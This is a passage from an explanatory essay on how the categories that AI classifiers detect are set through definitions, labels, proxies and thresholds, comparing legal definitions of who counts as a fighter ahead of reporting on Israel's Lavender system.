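# Who controls the category definitions that AI classifiers are trained to find

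## How a classifier gets its category

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories. Email services use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and social media companies use them to find posts that break their rules. Armed forces apply them to people. According to press reports, the Israeli military's Lavender system scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to Hamas. A classifier's target concept is what its makers want it to find, such as "spam" or "member of an armed group's fighting forces". Somebody has to decide what falls under that concept, and the category definition is the written rule that records the decision. Whoever can change the definition can change which people or cases the classifier identifies.

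It is hard to tell who controls a category's definition, because the wording only partly determines what the category means in practice. The people who label examples, choose data, set cut-offs and design accuracy tests also help define it, often without thinking of their work that way.

### From labelled examples to a list

A supervised classifier learns from examples that people have already sorted. Suppose a housing office receives 1,000 emails a week and wants complaints to reach a manager quickly. Staff go through a few thousand old emails and label each one "complaint" or "not a complaint". The program turns each email into features, which are facts a computer can count or compare, such as the words in the message, its length, and how often the sender has written before. During training, the program adjusts the weight of each feature until emails labeled "complaint" tend to score high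 and the rest tend to score low. It then scores each new email, say between 0 and 1, and flags every email that scores above a threshold the office picks, perhaps 0.7.

Suppose 20 of the week's 1,000 emails really are complaints. The base rate, meaning the category's share of all cases, is 2%. The filter flags 25 emails, of which 15 are complaints, so its precision (the share of flagged cases that belong to the category) is 60%. It misses the other 5 complaints. Its overall accuracy is much higher, at 98.5%, because it sorts 985 of the 1,000 emails correctly, but a filter that flagged nothing would get 980 right.

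Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Write b for the base rate, r for the share of true cases that the classifier catches, and f for the share of all other cases that it flags by mistake. Then:

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

In the housing office, r is 75% and f is about 1%. If half of the emails were complaints, the same two rates would give about 380 flagged emails, of which 375 would be correct, so precision would be near 99%.

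In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand and ran several AI models on them. Google's Gemma 4 had a precision of 42% on randomly drawn posts, of which 2.7% broke Bluesky's rules. Its precision was 87% on posts that Bluesky's own moderation service had already labelled as harmful, of which 83.7% broke the rules. If only the base rate had changed, its precision would have risen to about 99%. But the harmless posts in the second set were difficult ones that Bluesky's service had already mislabelled, and the reported figures imply that Gemma flagged roughly three quarters of them. Bluesky's service had the opposite weakness on the random posts, where it flagged only posts that broke the rules but missed 88% of the violations.

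### Five places where people set the category

The most obvious source of a classifier's category is the written definition, which has to settle questions such as whether a polite third request for the same repair counts as a complaint. Social scientists who count protests have faced similar questions for decades. They answer them in codebooks, which give labellers the definition, its exclusions and worked cases. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares four of these codebooks. One, from the conflict dataset ACLED, requires at least three participants and excludes events at which the protesters are violent. The codebook of the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, sets no minimum size and includes violent events. A report of angry youths smashing shop windows can therefore count as a protest in the second dataset but not in the first.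 Halterman and Keith do not rank the definitions by accuracy, because each serves a different purpose. The choice of definition still has large effects. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of the same texts counted as protests ranged from 5.5% to 72.0%, depending on the definition and the model that applied it.

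Labels can change even when the definition doesn't. If a codebook requires fifty protesters and a news report gives no crowd size, there is no correct answer, but a labeller working on a yes-or-no dataset must still choose one. Mamaev and colleagues point out that the rule for settling such cases becomes part of the labels. An instruction to count doubtful cases as "yes" widens the category without changing the definition. Labels also go out of date. *Case as Judge* (2026), a paper on content moderation, presents a dataset of 50,000 notes, 10,000 of which changed labels when the policy changed. A classifier trained on the earlier labels would keep applying the earlier policy.

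Many target concepts aren't recorded directly in the data, so developers use a proxy, a recorded fact that stands in for the concept. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, discuss COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". This definition counts false arrests and omits crimes that lead to no arrest. A change in policing can therefore alter who counts as a reoffender, even if the software and its documentation stay the same. Their other example is American hospitals, where models that select patients for extra care often use the cost of care as a proxy for the need for care. Black patients had very different past costs from white patients with comparable needs, partly because Black patients had less access to care. In one such model,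 only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

Even when the definition, labels and proxies are fixed, the threshold determines how much the category includes. British police search a national database of custody photographs with face recognition software that scores how closely two faces match. Each search looks for one person, not a type of person, but "potential match" still works as a category, and the threshold sets the lowest score that qualifies. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of the software at two thresholds. At 0.9, no search for a person absent from the database returned a false match. At 0.8, such searches returned one for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects, and for 9.9% of Black women, so lowering the threshold affected some groups much more than others.

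At the stricter setting of 0.9, the software put the right person first in 91.9% of the searches where the database held a photograph of them, against 99.9% with no threshold. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold after learning of the bias in September 2024. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained about the loss of leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month. These changes narrowed and then widened the category "potential match", while its name and the software stayed the same. The Home Office, in its *Summary* (2025) of the tests, stresses that trained officers must check every potential match before anyone acts on it. That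 safeguard limits the harm from a false match, but officers check only the faces that the search returns.

The last place a classifier gets its category is the set of labelled cases that developers use to measure accuracy. Majumdar and colleagues agreed with Bluesky's moderation service on 83.7% of the posts it had labelled as harmful. The same decisions would score 100% if measured against Bluesky's own labels. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison because, as Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) observe in *CoPE*, platforms seldom release their internal test sets. They add that the data behind enforcement thresholds often stays undisclosed.

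### Two faults, and why accuracy figures reveal only one

A classifier makes a sorting error when it puts a case in the wrong category under a definition that everyone accepts. The housing office's 10 false alarms and 5 missed complaints are sorting errors. The definition itself can also be faulty, either because it never suited its purpose or because it has changed since people agreed on it.

Suppose the housing office comes under pressure to show that it takes complaints seriously. Someone tells the labellers to count any email that expresses dissatisfaction as a complaint, and the office retrains its filter on the new labels. Under the wider definition, 60 of the week's emails are complaints.

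| Filter | Definition used to check it | Complaints that week | Flagged | Correctly flagged | Precision | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 20 | 25 | 15 | 60% | 25% |
| Retrained | Widened | 60 | 75 | 45 | 60% | 25% |
| Retrained | Original | 20 | 75 | 15 | 20% | 25% |

Anyone who compared the office's performance figures before and after would be looking at the first two rows and would find the same precision and the same share of missed cases. Yet the filter now flags three times as many emails, and four in five of them are not complaints in the sense that the manager first had in mind. The figures hold steady because the test labels come from the same codebook as the training labels, so a change in the codebook moves both together. Only a check against the old definition brings the change to light. (A longer list would give it away here, but an office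 whose volume of mail varies from week to week could easily put that down to a busy month.)

Halterman and Keith make a similar distinction between errors of conceptualization, which come from an incomplete definition, and errors of operationalization, which come from misapplying one. They tested the difference on simulated data in which peaceful protests slightly raised an outcome and violent events strongly lowered it. The simulated researcher wanted to estimate the effect of peaceful protests alone. One codebook excluded violence by protesters, and the other didn't mention it. The researcher had 10,000 machine labels, 1,000 labels from experts who applied the codebook without error, and a statistical method that uses the expert labels to correct the machine's mistakes. Over 250 runs, the estimates based on the complete codebook were right on average, and they became more precise as the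 machine made fewer errors. The estimates based on the incomplete codebook were wrong at every level of machine accuracy, because the expert labels used for correction followed the same incomplete definition.

Even an excellent precision figure may not measure the category that matters. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live face recognition cameras in 2024–25 were true, a precision of 99.5%. An alert is true if the camera matched a passer-by to the right watchlist entry. The 99.5% does not measure whether that person belonged on the watchlist.

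### Construct validity

Psychologists, education researchers and political scientists have long asked whether an instrument measures the concept it is meant to measure, a property they call construct validity. Computing's current use of the idea comes from Jacobs and Wallach. They define a construct as a concept that nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a patient's need for care. A system has to infer it from things people can record, and each step of that inference rests on assumptions. They argue that many of the harms researchers discuss as unfairness in algorithms arise from a mismatch between the concept and what the system measures.

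Validity is separate from reliability, which is the tendency of an instrument to give similar results for similar inputs. One New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on an effectiveness model one year and 96 the next, which is a failure of reliability. A reliable instrument can still lack validity if it measures the wrong thing. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models judge whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, both before and after the claims were edited. The verdict stayed the same 94.5% of the time when an edit left the degree of overclaiming unchanged, but it changed only 31.9% of the time when an edit altered that degree.

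Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity as a matter of degree, which people establish by argument and by several kinds of check. One is to ask whether the measure covers the whole concept and nothing else. Another is to compare it with other measures of the same concept, though they warn that agreement can hide a shared fault. COMPAS scores, for example, would probably agree with those of any other tool that relies on arrests. The approach is also limited when people dispute the concept itself, as they do with fairness. Analysis can show which understanding of fairness a system embodies, but the choice between understandings is a dispute about values, and Jacobs and Wallach want people to conduct it openly instead of hiding it in mathematics. Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, goes further and calls measurement a hidden form of governance, because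 it settles "which individuals belong in which categories" at a stage of the work that few outsiders see.

### Learning the definition from labels, or reading it from a prompt

Like most older moderation tools, the housing office's filter learned its category, "complaint", only from labelled examples. As OpenAI explains in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from what the labelled cases have in common. Changing the category means collecting new labels and retraining. A prompted classifier is a language model that receives the written definition with each case and applies it, so editing the text changes the category immediately. OpenAI uses a prompted classifier internally and says that it often starts with stricter policies when it deploys a new model and adjusts them later. Prompted classifiers need more computing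 power, and classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform them. OpenAI therefore uses small trained classifiers to choose which content the slower model examines, so the category depends on both the labels and the written definition.

Prompting puts the definition where people can read it, which helps anyone who wants to know what a system is meant to detect. It also makes the category much easier to change, because deleting a paragraph from a prompt takes seconds, while relabelling thousands of cases takes staff and time and leaves files behind. Majumdar and colleagues found that adding Bluesky's detailed rules and exceptions to the bare names and descriptions of its categories roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged. This suggests that removing such details from a policy would widen the category.

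A language model may not apply the definition in its prompt, because it has already learned a meaning for words like "riot" in training. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, attached the category names in a codebook to the wrong definitions and found that small models did worse, a sign that they relied more on the name than on the definition. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, ran a similar test on GPT-4 and three smaller models and concluded that the use of a supplied definition was "neither guaranteed nor consistent". When GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, shuffling the definitions lowered its score only from 0.83 to 0.74, where 0 is chance. All of these models are now old, and Mamaev and colleagues tested newer ones. For every concept, exchanging one definition for another changed more labels than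 rewording the definition did, which is good evidence that the written definition now has an effect of its own.

Models built for safety work can be harder to redirect to new categories than general ones. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard, a Meta model trained to detect a fixed list of harms, on the random Bluesky posts. On a combined measure of precision and missed cases, it scored 0.14, against 0.44 for the general model Meta built it from, and giving it Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap. A platform that relied on Llama Guard would largely have enforced Meta's categories, even with its own policy in the prompt.

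## Who counts as a fighter: the competing legal definitions

"Fighter" is the most important category in war because the law allows an army to deliberately kill the people in it. A system such as Israel's Lavender needs a definition of that category, but lawyers have not agreed on one. Every definition covers the person who fires a rocket, but they differ over the people who built it, paid for it or cooked for the crew, and over anyone who has since left the group.

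### Soldiers, civilians and members of armed groups

The laws of war require each side in a conflict to distinguish fighters from civilians and to direct attacks only at fighters and other military targets, a rule known as the principle of distinction. An attack on a military target can be lawful even if the attacker expects it to kill civilians nearby, as long as the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military gain. Schmitt (2020), in *International humanitarian law and the targeting of non-state intelligence personnel and objects*, notes that people who have lost civilian protection are not counted in that expected harm. A wider definition of "fighter" therefore adds targets and reduces the number of deaths that an attacker has to justify.

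Two treaties of 1977, the Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions, protect civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Neither the Conventions nor the Protocols define direct participation in hostilities. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocols. The US government accepts the principle behind the rule as customary law, which comes from the consistent practice of states, but it does not accept the Protocols' wording.

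A state's own law determines who belongs to its army, and soldiers have uniforms, units and, when they leave, discharge papers. The enemy may legally attack them at any time, even while they sleep, and regardless of their job. The exceptions are medical and religious staff, and anyone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight.

Armed groups have no formal membership records, or they hide them. People may be attached to a group by choice, by force or through their clan, and many never wear anything that identifies them with it. Some groups also govern territory. Schmitt describes Hamas, Hezbollah, the Taliban and Islamic State as mixed groups, whose courts, police, schools or welfare offices may have little to do with the fighting. "Member of Hamas" and "member of Hamas's fighting forces" are therefore different categories, and a classifier trained to find the first would flag teachers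 and court clerks as well as rocket crews.

### The Red Cross test

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, made the most influential attempt to fill the gap in the treaties. Its *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) followed five meetings of 40 to 50 military, government and academic lawyers between 2003 and 2008. The lawyers could not agree on key points, so the ICRC published the guidance as its own view, and it stresses that the guidance is not legally binding.

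An act counts as direct participation only if it has three elements. The first is a threshold of harm, which means the act must be likely to damage the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people, or destroy objects, that the law protects. Any military damage is enough, however slight, and an unarmed person can cause it, for example by tapping the phones of the enemy's high command. Refusing to act as an informant does not meet the threshold, because failing to help an army does not harm it.

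Direct causation, the second element, excludes the most people. The act must cause the harm in one step, or be an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does. Planting a roadside bomb qualifies, but assembling and storing it in a workshop does not, even though an unbroken chain of events may lead from the workshop to the explosion. Whether the act is indispensable does not matter. Delivering meals to the front line is indirect participation even though an army cannot fight without food, while one of several lookouts at an ambush takes a direct part even if the ambush could have succeeded without that lookout. A civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position loses protection from attack. If the same driver takes it from a factory to a port, an enemy may still attack the truck but must count the driver as a civilian when weighing the harm.

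The last element, belligerent nexus, requires that the act be designed to support one party to the conflict by harming another. Bank robbers who shoot at police during a war do not meet this condition, and neither do villagers who defend themselves against looting soldiers. (Whether a criminal gang is a party to an armed conflict at all is a separate question, and the main one in dispute over the American strikes on alleged drug boats.) The ICRC looks at the purpose of the act and largely ignores the person's state of mind. A child forced to fight can therefore lose protection, but a driver who does not know that his vehicle contains a bomb keeps it.

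These elements also determine who belongs to an armed group. The ICRC counts people as members of a group's forces only if they have a continuous combat function, a lasting role that involves direct participation in hostilities. People whose role is to prepare, carry out or command attacks qualify, as does a recruit whom the group has trained and equipped to fight, even before the recruit's first attack. Recruiters, trainers, financiers and propagandists do not qualify, nor do people who buy, smuggle, make or maintain weapons outside specific operations. This holds even if they work for the group every day and travel with it. The ICRC compares them to the civilian contractors who accompany a state's army.

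Civilians and members of an armed group's forces regain protection from attack at different times. A civilian who takes part in an ambush may be attacked while preparing for it, travelling to it, fighting and withdrawing, but is protected again after hiding the weapon and returning to other activities. If he joins another ambush the next week, he loses and regains protection again, which critics call a revolving door. The ICRC defends this as a deliberate feature of the law, arguing that even repeated participation does not reliably predict what a civilian will do next. A member of the group's forces remains a target until his combat function ends. It can end without an announcement, through a lasting physical separation from the group and a return to civilian life, or through a permanent move to a political or administrative job within it.

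### The American test

The US government rejects significant parts of this guidance. Its own rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015), last updated in July 2023. That update changed the rule for doubtful cases, discussed below. It seems to have left the membership rules much as they were in the 2016 edition, judging by the passages quoted in *A Living Document* (2024), a review by Jenny Maddocks. She teaches law at West Point and was a British Army lawyer for more than thirteen years.

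Under the Manual, belonging to a hostile armed group is enough to make someone a target, even if the person never takes a direct part in hostilities. The department reasons that members share the group's hostile intent and that the group can give any of them a combat role at any time.

Membership may be formal. Evidence for it includes a rank, an oath of loyalty, a uniform or a name on a membership list. Since members often conceal their links, the Manual also lists less direct signs:

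- acting at the group's direction or within its command structure;
- doing a job for the group that a soldier would normally do for a state;
- taking a direct part in hostilities, with attention to how often and how intensively;
- using safehouses, training camps or bases that the group would close to outsiders;
- travelling along the group's clandestine routes, or with its members in remote places or during operations.

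Several of these signs are proxies. An analyst who cannot observe membership directly instead records where a person slept and which road he took. The Manual does not specify how much weight each sign should carry or how many are enough, so two analysts with the same file could reach different answers without either misreading the Manual.

The Department of Defense also treats someone who hasn't joined a group as "functionally (i.e., constructively)" part of it if he or she is integrated into it closely enough to share its hostile intent. Signs of this include following the group's directions and performing tasks like those of a state's combat, combat support or combat service support troops. Combat support means fire support and operational help for fighting units. Combat service support covers whatever sustains an army in the field, including the work of drivers, mechanics, supply clerks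 and cooks. The American test differs most from the ICRC's here, because under the ICRC's test most people in these jobs remain civilians.

The Manual's account of direct participation by civilians is also broader than the ICRC's. It includes acts that give an enemy real and substantial help to fight or keep fighting. The ICRC sets three conditions that an act must meet, while the department lists considerations that "may be relevant", including the act's value to the war effort. A footnote quotes a 1989 memorandum in which W. Hays Parks, an army lawyer, argued that the civilian scientists of the Manhattan Project had been legitimate targets because their work mattered more than any service they could have given in uniform. The ICRC lists scientific research as indirect participation. The Manual does exclude people who merely sympathise, pay taxes, buy war bonds, write opinion columns, police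 ordinary crime or work in a munitions factory far from the fighting.

Political leaders who are not members of an armed group become lawful targets if they have operational command of its forces, or plan or authorise an operation. The department applies the same rule to its own side. An enemy could lawfully attack the US president, who commands the armed forces, but a monarch whose role is ceremonial would not be a lawful target.

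Leaving a group is harder under the Manual than under the ICRC's test. A member must have clearly cut ties, for example by formally renouncing allegiance, or by joining a reconciliation programme and swearing loyalty to the government. The passage of time counts only alongside other evidence. The former member must show the opposing forces "clearly and affirmatively" that he or she will take no further part. The Manual also rejects the "revolving door" of protection for civilians who never joined but keep returning to the fighting, so they remain targets between attacks.

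### The Israeli Supreme Court's ruling

In December 2006 the Israeli Supreme Court ruled on a challenge to the army's policy of targeted killings in the West Bank and Gaza. The government had asked the judges to recognise a third category, "unlawful combatants", between soldiers and civilians. The judges declined to do this under existing law, and held that militants were civilians whom the army could attack only for such time as they took a direct part in hostilities.

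The court then read "direct part" fairly broadly. It included people who gather intelligence on the army, carry fighters to and from the fighting, or operate or service weapons at any distance from the battlefield. In a passage that the Department of Defense quotes in its Manual, the judges rejected the idea that only the last person in the chain of command takes a direct part, and included whoever planned the attack, decided on it or sent the attacker. They excluded people who sell food or medicine to militants, give them money or general logistical help, or spread their propaganda. They held that a civilian truck driver who takes ammunition to the place where fighters will use it is taking a direct part, which broadly matches the position the ICRC took three years later.

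The judges looked for a middle course on timing. The army must not harm a civilian who took part in hostilities once or sporadically and then broke away, entirely or for a long period. But someone who has made a militant organisation his home, and who rests between attacks only to prepare for the next one, is not protected while he rests. The army would have to examine the cases between these two, which the court called grey cases, one by one.

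The judges also set conditions for every strike. The army needs well-founded information about who the person is and what he has done, and it bears a heavy burden of proof. It may not kill someone whom it could arrest without undue risk to its soldiers. The expected harm to bystanders must be proportionate, and an independent investigation must follow each attack. The ICRC and the Department of Defense also require precautions before an attack, but the ruling adds a later check on how the army applied the definition.

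### The Guantanamo definitions

The United States developed a parallel definition for detention. In July 2004 the Pentagon created tribunals to decide whether the men it held at Guantanamo Bay were "enemy combatants". The tribunals applied a definition that covered anyone who was "part of or supporting" the Taliban, al-Qaeda or associated forces in hostilities against the United States or its partners. The definition left open how much support was necessary and whether it had to be given knowingly.

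Judge Joyce Hens Green, who heard detainees' challenges in Washington, tested the government's definition with invented people. One was a little old lady in Switzerland who writes cheques to what she thinks is a charity for Afghan orphans but is really a front for al-Qaeda. Another taught English to the son of an al-Qaeda member. The government's lawyer maintained that the military could detain both. Green recorded the exchange in her January 2005 ruling and criticised the definition as vague and overly broad. Her old lady is an early example of a boundary case, a case on which competing definitions give different answers. She was a good test because she differed from a terrorist financier only in what she knew, and the government's answer showed that its definition did not take that knowledge into account.

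The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that detainees could challenge their detention before ordinary judges, and those judges asked what definition the government was using. In March 2009 the new Obama administration dropped the term "enemy combatant" and claimed authority to detain people who were "part of, or substantially supported" the Taliban, al-Qaeda or associated forces. It said that unwitting or insignificant support would not justify detention, but it did not define "substantially".

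Trial judges disagreed within weeks about the new phrase, "substantially supported". In *Gherebi v. Obama*, Judge Reggie Walton accepted it but confined it to people inside the enemy's command structure. Judge John Bates soon afterwards refused to treat support as a separate ground for detention. The appeals court in Washington took a broader view in January 2010, when it upheld the detention of Ghaleb al-Bihani, who had cooked for a brigade allied with the Taliban and carried a weapon that it gave him. Citing the ICRC's guidance, al-Bihani had argued that he was in effect a civilian contractor. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) recounts that Judge Stephen Williams found it "senseless" that the president could use force against fighters at the front but not against "the armed people who enabled them to fight". Congress wrote "substantially supported" into law at the end of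 2011.

"Part of" also became easier to satisfy, though the wording stayed the same, because judges accepted more kinds of evidence for it. Walton had required a place in the command structure. Later in 2010, the appeals court held that such a place was sufficient proof but not necessary. It also called a stay at an al-Qaeda guesthouse "overwhelming" evidence of membership, reasoning in a 2011 case that a visitor to Afghanistan was very unlikely to end up in one by mistake.

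The Department of Defense then brought these rulings into the law of targeting, citing them to support its signs of membership, including guesthouses, clandestine routes and travelling companions. Maddocks considers them a poor source for three reasons. The rulings concern detention, and armies may detain civilians who merely threaten security but may attack civilians only for taking a direct part in hostilities. American judges also tend to defer to the government on matters of war, so in these rulings they largely accepted the government's own reading of its powers. Finally, the facts came from one conflict, and a guesthouse may be strong evidence of membership in one war but not in another.

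The department mostly cites the rulings with "cf.", which lawyers use when a source supports a point only by analogy. But the Manual warns that the standards for targeting and detention often differ significantly, and that the power to detain extends beyond people who have taken a direct part in hostilities. The analogy is therefore hard to defend without an argument for each sign, and the footnotes mainly provide quotations. Maddocks reports that the Manual elsewhere accepts that people who substantially support a group's operations may count as constructive members, a standard that resembles the 2009 detention test.

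Suppose that 60% of a group's members have stayed in one of its guesthouses. Among foreigners captured near a front line, perhaps half are members, and only 1% of the rest have stayed in such a house. A court that treated everyone who had stayed in one as a member would be right about 98% of the time, so it could be correct to rely on that sign. In a town that the group governs, perhaps 2% of residents are members, and 5% of the others have used its buildings because they had nowhere else to go. An army that used the same sign there would be wrong about roughly four in five of the people it flagged.

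### The case for each test

Krebsbach, a lawyer in the US Marine Corps, argues for the wider test on grounds of parity. He compares a Marine infantryman and a Marine clerk with a fighter in an armed group and a driver for one of its leaders. An enemy may attack either Marine at any time. Under the ICRC's test, the US may attack the fighter at any time but the driver only while he takes a direct part in hostilities, even though he serves the same organisation and could pick up a rifle tomorrow. Krebsbach thinks this rewards people for fighting outside the law. He would instead ask whether, in all the circumstances, a member of a state's armed forces would normally perform the person's role.

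Schmitt adds the practical objection that a uniform, such as the one Colombia's FARC rebels wore, can show that someone belongs to an armed group without showing what job he does. If the law protects members without a combat function, a soldier may have to hold fire against a person who is plainly part of the enemy's forces. Schmitt also worries that the ICRC's approach gives groups less reason to mark their members, and unmarked fighters endanger the civilians around them.

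Krebsbach reports a partial reply to the parity argument from Nils Melzer, the lawyer who led the ICRC's work on the guidance. Melzer argues that if a group arms its administrative staff and expects them to fight when needed, they have a combat function and the enemy may attack them at any time. This removes much of the difference between the Marine clerk and the armed driver. The main disagreement is over people who support a group but are not expected to fight.

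Whether people who cook, drive or repair equipment for an armed group may be attacked depends on whom they are compared with. Krebsbach compares them with uniformed support troops, and the ICRC with civilian contractors, whom an enemy may not attack for doing such work. Maddocks accepts the parity argument against the ICRC but thinks the Manual goes too far. She points out that states employ many civilian officials and contractors who keep their protection, and that the Manual makes no similar allowance for people who do the same work for an armed group. A test meant to treat the two sides equally can therefore leave a group's civilian helpers worse off than a state's.

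The ICRC also defends the narrower test as a way to reduce error, arguing that an attacker must not infer membership from family ties, loose association or anything else that invites mistakes or abuse. An observer might at least see what a person does for a group. Loose links are much more common than fighting, especially where a group controls the roads, clinics and jobs, and a test that accepts them as evidence will catch people who had no real choice about having them. Krebsbach concedes that, without uniforms, it may be extremely difficult to tell a driver who belongs to the group from one who merely works for it. He answers that an army should attack a driver as a member only once it has established that he is one.

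On balance, the parity argument is strong for people whom a group has armed, trained and placed under orders, and much weaker for others. It shows that membership can matter apart from any particular attack, but not that staying in a safehouse or cooking for fighters is good evidence of membership.

### What to do in cases of doubt

Any definition leaves some people's status uncertain, and the rule for those cases can matter as much as the definition. Under the first Additional Protocol, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. The ICRC applies this presumption both to doubt about whether someone has joined a group's forces and to doubt about whether a particular act amounts to direct participation. An attacker does not need the certainty required in a criminal trial, and how sure they must be depends on the intelligence available, the urgency of the situation and the harm a mistake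 in either direction would cause.

Until 2023 the Manual took the opposite position, denying in an earlier edition quoted by Krebsbach that customary law contained any legal presumption of civilian status. Lawfare describes the July 2023 update as a reversal on this point and attributes the changes largely to criticism from legal experts and members of Congress. According to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), the department now recognises a presumption that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates they are military objectives. In a statement carried by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the department also affirmed that commanders may still act quickly on a good-faith assessment of what they know.

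It is unclear how the new presumption fits with the old rule on leaving a group. If intelligence suggests that a man has quit but he has never told the other side, the presumption points towards sparing him, while the rule that he must demonstrate his departure points towards treating him as a member. Maddocks wants the Manual to state that the duties that apply in cases of doubt also apply to former members. She also considers the demand for proof unrealistic for people who still live under the group's control, where swearing loyalty to the government could be dangerous or impossible. And because time alone does not count as proof of leaving, an army could rely on old intelligence about someone who left years ago.

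Lawyers have also disagreed about how to treat cases that the definition leaves unclear. In a 2004 article quoted by Krebsbach, Schmitt argued for treating them as direct participation, because civilians would then have a reason to stay well away from the fighting. Melzer replied that this would only expose more civilians to mistaken or arbitrary attack. Schmitt's argument depends on people knowing what counts as direct participation and being free to keep well away from it, and many people who live under an armed group do not have that freedom.

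A presumption of civilian status applies only when a person's status is in doubt. It can protect a man who might be an armed group's cook, but not if he is known to be the cook and the definition counts cooks as members. This limit matters to anyone who builds a classifier, because a broader definition can remove doubt without adding any information about the person, and the presumption then applies less often.

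### Seven people under four definitions

The table applies each definition to the same people. Each person works regularly for the group in the role described and does nothing else, except for the former member, who has gone home without renouncing anything. "Disputed" means that the wording allows both answers or that lawyers disagree about how to apply it. The last column is about detention, which is less serious than killing but is included because the Manual draws on detention rulings.

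| Person | ICRC guidance | Department of Defense Manual | Israeli ruling of 2006 | US detention definition of 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb maker with no particular attack in view | Protected | Target | Disputed | Detainable |
| Smuggler who supplies the group's weapons stores | Protected | Target | Disputed | Detainable |
| Unarmed cook | Protected | Disputed, probably a target | Protected | Disputed, probably detainable |
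| Financier who knows where the money goes | Protected | Disputed | Protected | Detainable if the support is substantial |
| Police officer in a force that the group runs | Protected, but disputed if the force has military tasks | Protected, but disputed if the force has military tasks | Not addressed | Disputed |
| Political official with no part in military decisions | Protected | Disputed, probably protected | Probably protected | Disputed |
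| Former member | Protected after a lasting break | Disputed | Protected after a long break, otherwise disputed | Disputed |

The ICRC and the United States disagree most sharply about bomb makers. Building bombs for a group is the kind of work that a state gives to soldiers, so the Manual's membership test easily covers it. Maddocks doesn't defend the Manual's full breadth, but he also thinks the ICRC is wrong about bomb makers, because some tasks are integral to a group's ability to fight even without a direct causal link to a particular harm. The Israeli judges counted people who service weapons but did not decide whether someone who makes them in a workshop also counts. They also left the smuggler's case open, because their ruling on ammunition drivers depended on where the ammunition was going.

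The Manual's treatment of support leaves the status of the cook and the financier uncertain. An army's cooks and pay clerks are service support troops, which suggests that an armed group's cooks and accountants are members. Schmitt would count those whose financial or logistical work keeps the armed wing functioning. But the Manual also exempts people who make general contributions to a war effort, and it words that exemption in terms of citizens and "their State". It is unclear whether the exemption covers a shopkeeper who pays a tax to an armed group, and Maddocks notes the lack of any exception for people who only loosely support a group, for example by providing food.

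Whether a police officer counts as a fighter can depend on whether the test is applied to the organisation or to the individual. The ICRC and the Department of Defense both treat ordinary policing as civilian work. But Schmitt asks first whether an organisation as a whole belongs to the group's armed forces, and only then who its members are. His example is the National Security Force in Gaza, which Hamas commanded. It guarded the border, which is a civilian task, and also gave early warning of attack, which is a military one. On his reading, the force can count as part of Hamas's armed forces, which would make its personnel members alongside the fighters of the al-Qassam Brigades, Hamas's military wing. Only a clearly separate department with no military task would be excluded. The ICRC's test for irregular forces depends on each person's own function, so officers in the same force could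 have different statuses. A dataset that recorded only a person's employer would follow Schmitt's approach, even if its makers didn't know of it.

The ICRC does not count a group's political wing as part of its armed forces, and under the Manual, leaders outside those forces can be targeted only if they command, plan or authorise operations, or otherwise take a direct part in hostilities. But the Manual also lists "following directions issued by the group or its leaders" as a sign of functional membership, and any official of a governing group does that. Maddocks would like an explicit warning that people in political and social wings can remain civilians.

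One former member did win his detention case. In 2009 Judge Richard Leon ordered the release of Abd al-Rahim Janko, who had stayed at an al-Qaeda guesthouse and attended a training camp before al-Qaeda tortured him as a suspected spy and the Taliban imprisoned him. Leon found that any tie had ended by the time American forces detained him. Few people who leave an armed group have such clear evidence of the break.

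The job titles in the table also leave out facts that could change the answer. Al-Bihani was a cook, but he carried a weapon from his brigade near a front line. If his commanders expected him to use it, Melzer would probably have counted him as a fighter too, and the ICRC's test and the American one would have given the same result.

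## How the category "Hamas operative" was reportedly widened

Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation that +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site Local Call published on 3 April 2024. Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist, interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and worked directly with AI used to pick people to kill. He refers to some of them by a letter and leaves the others unnamed. The Guardian's own story rests on the same testimony, which +972 had shared with it (Fortune, 2024).

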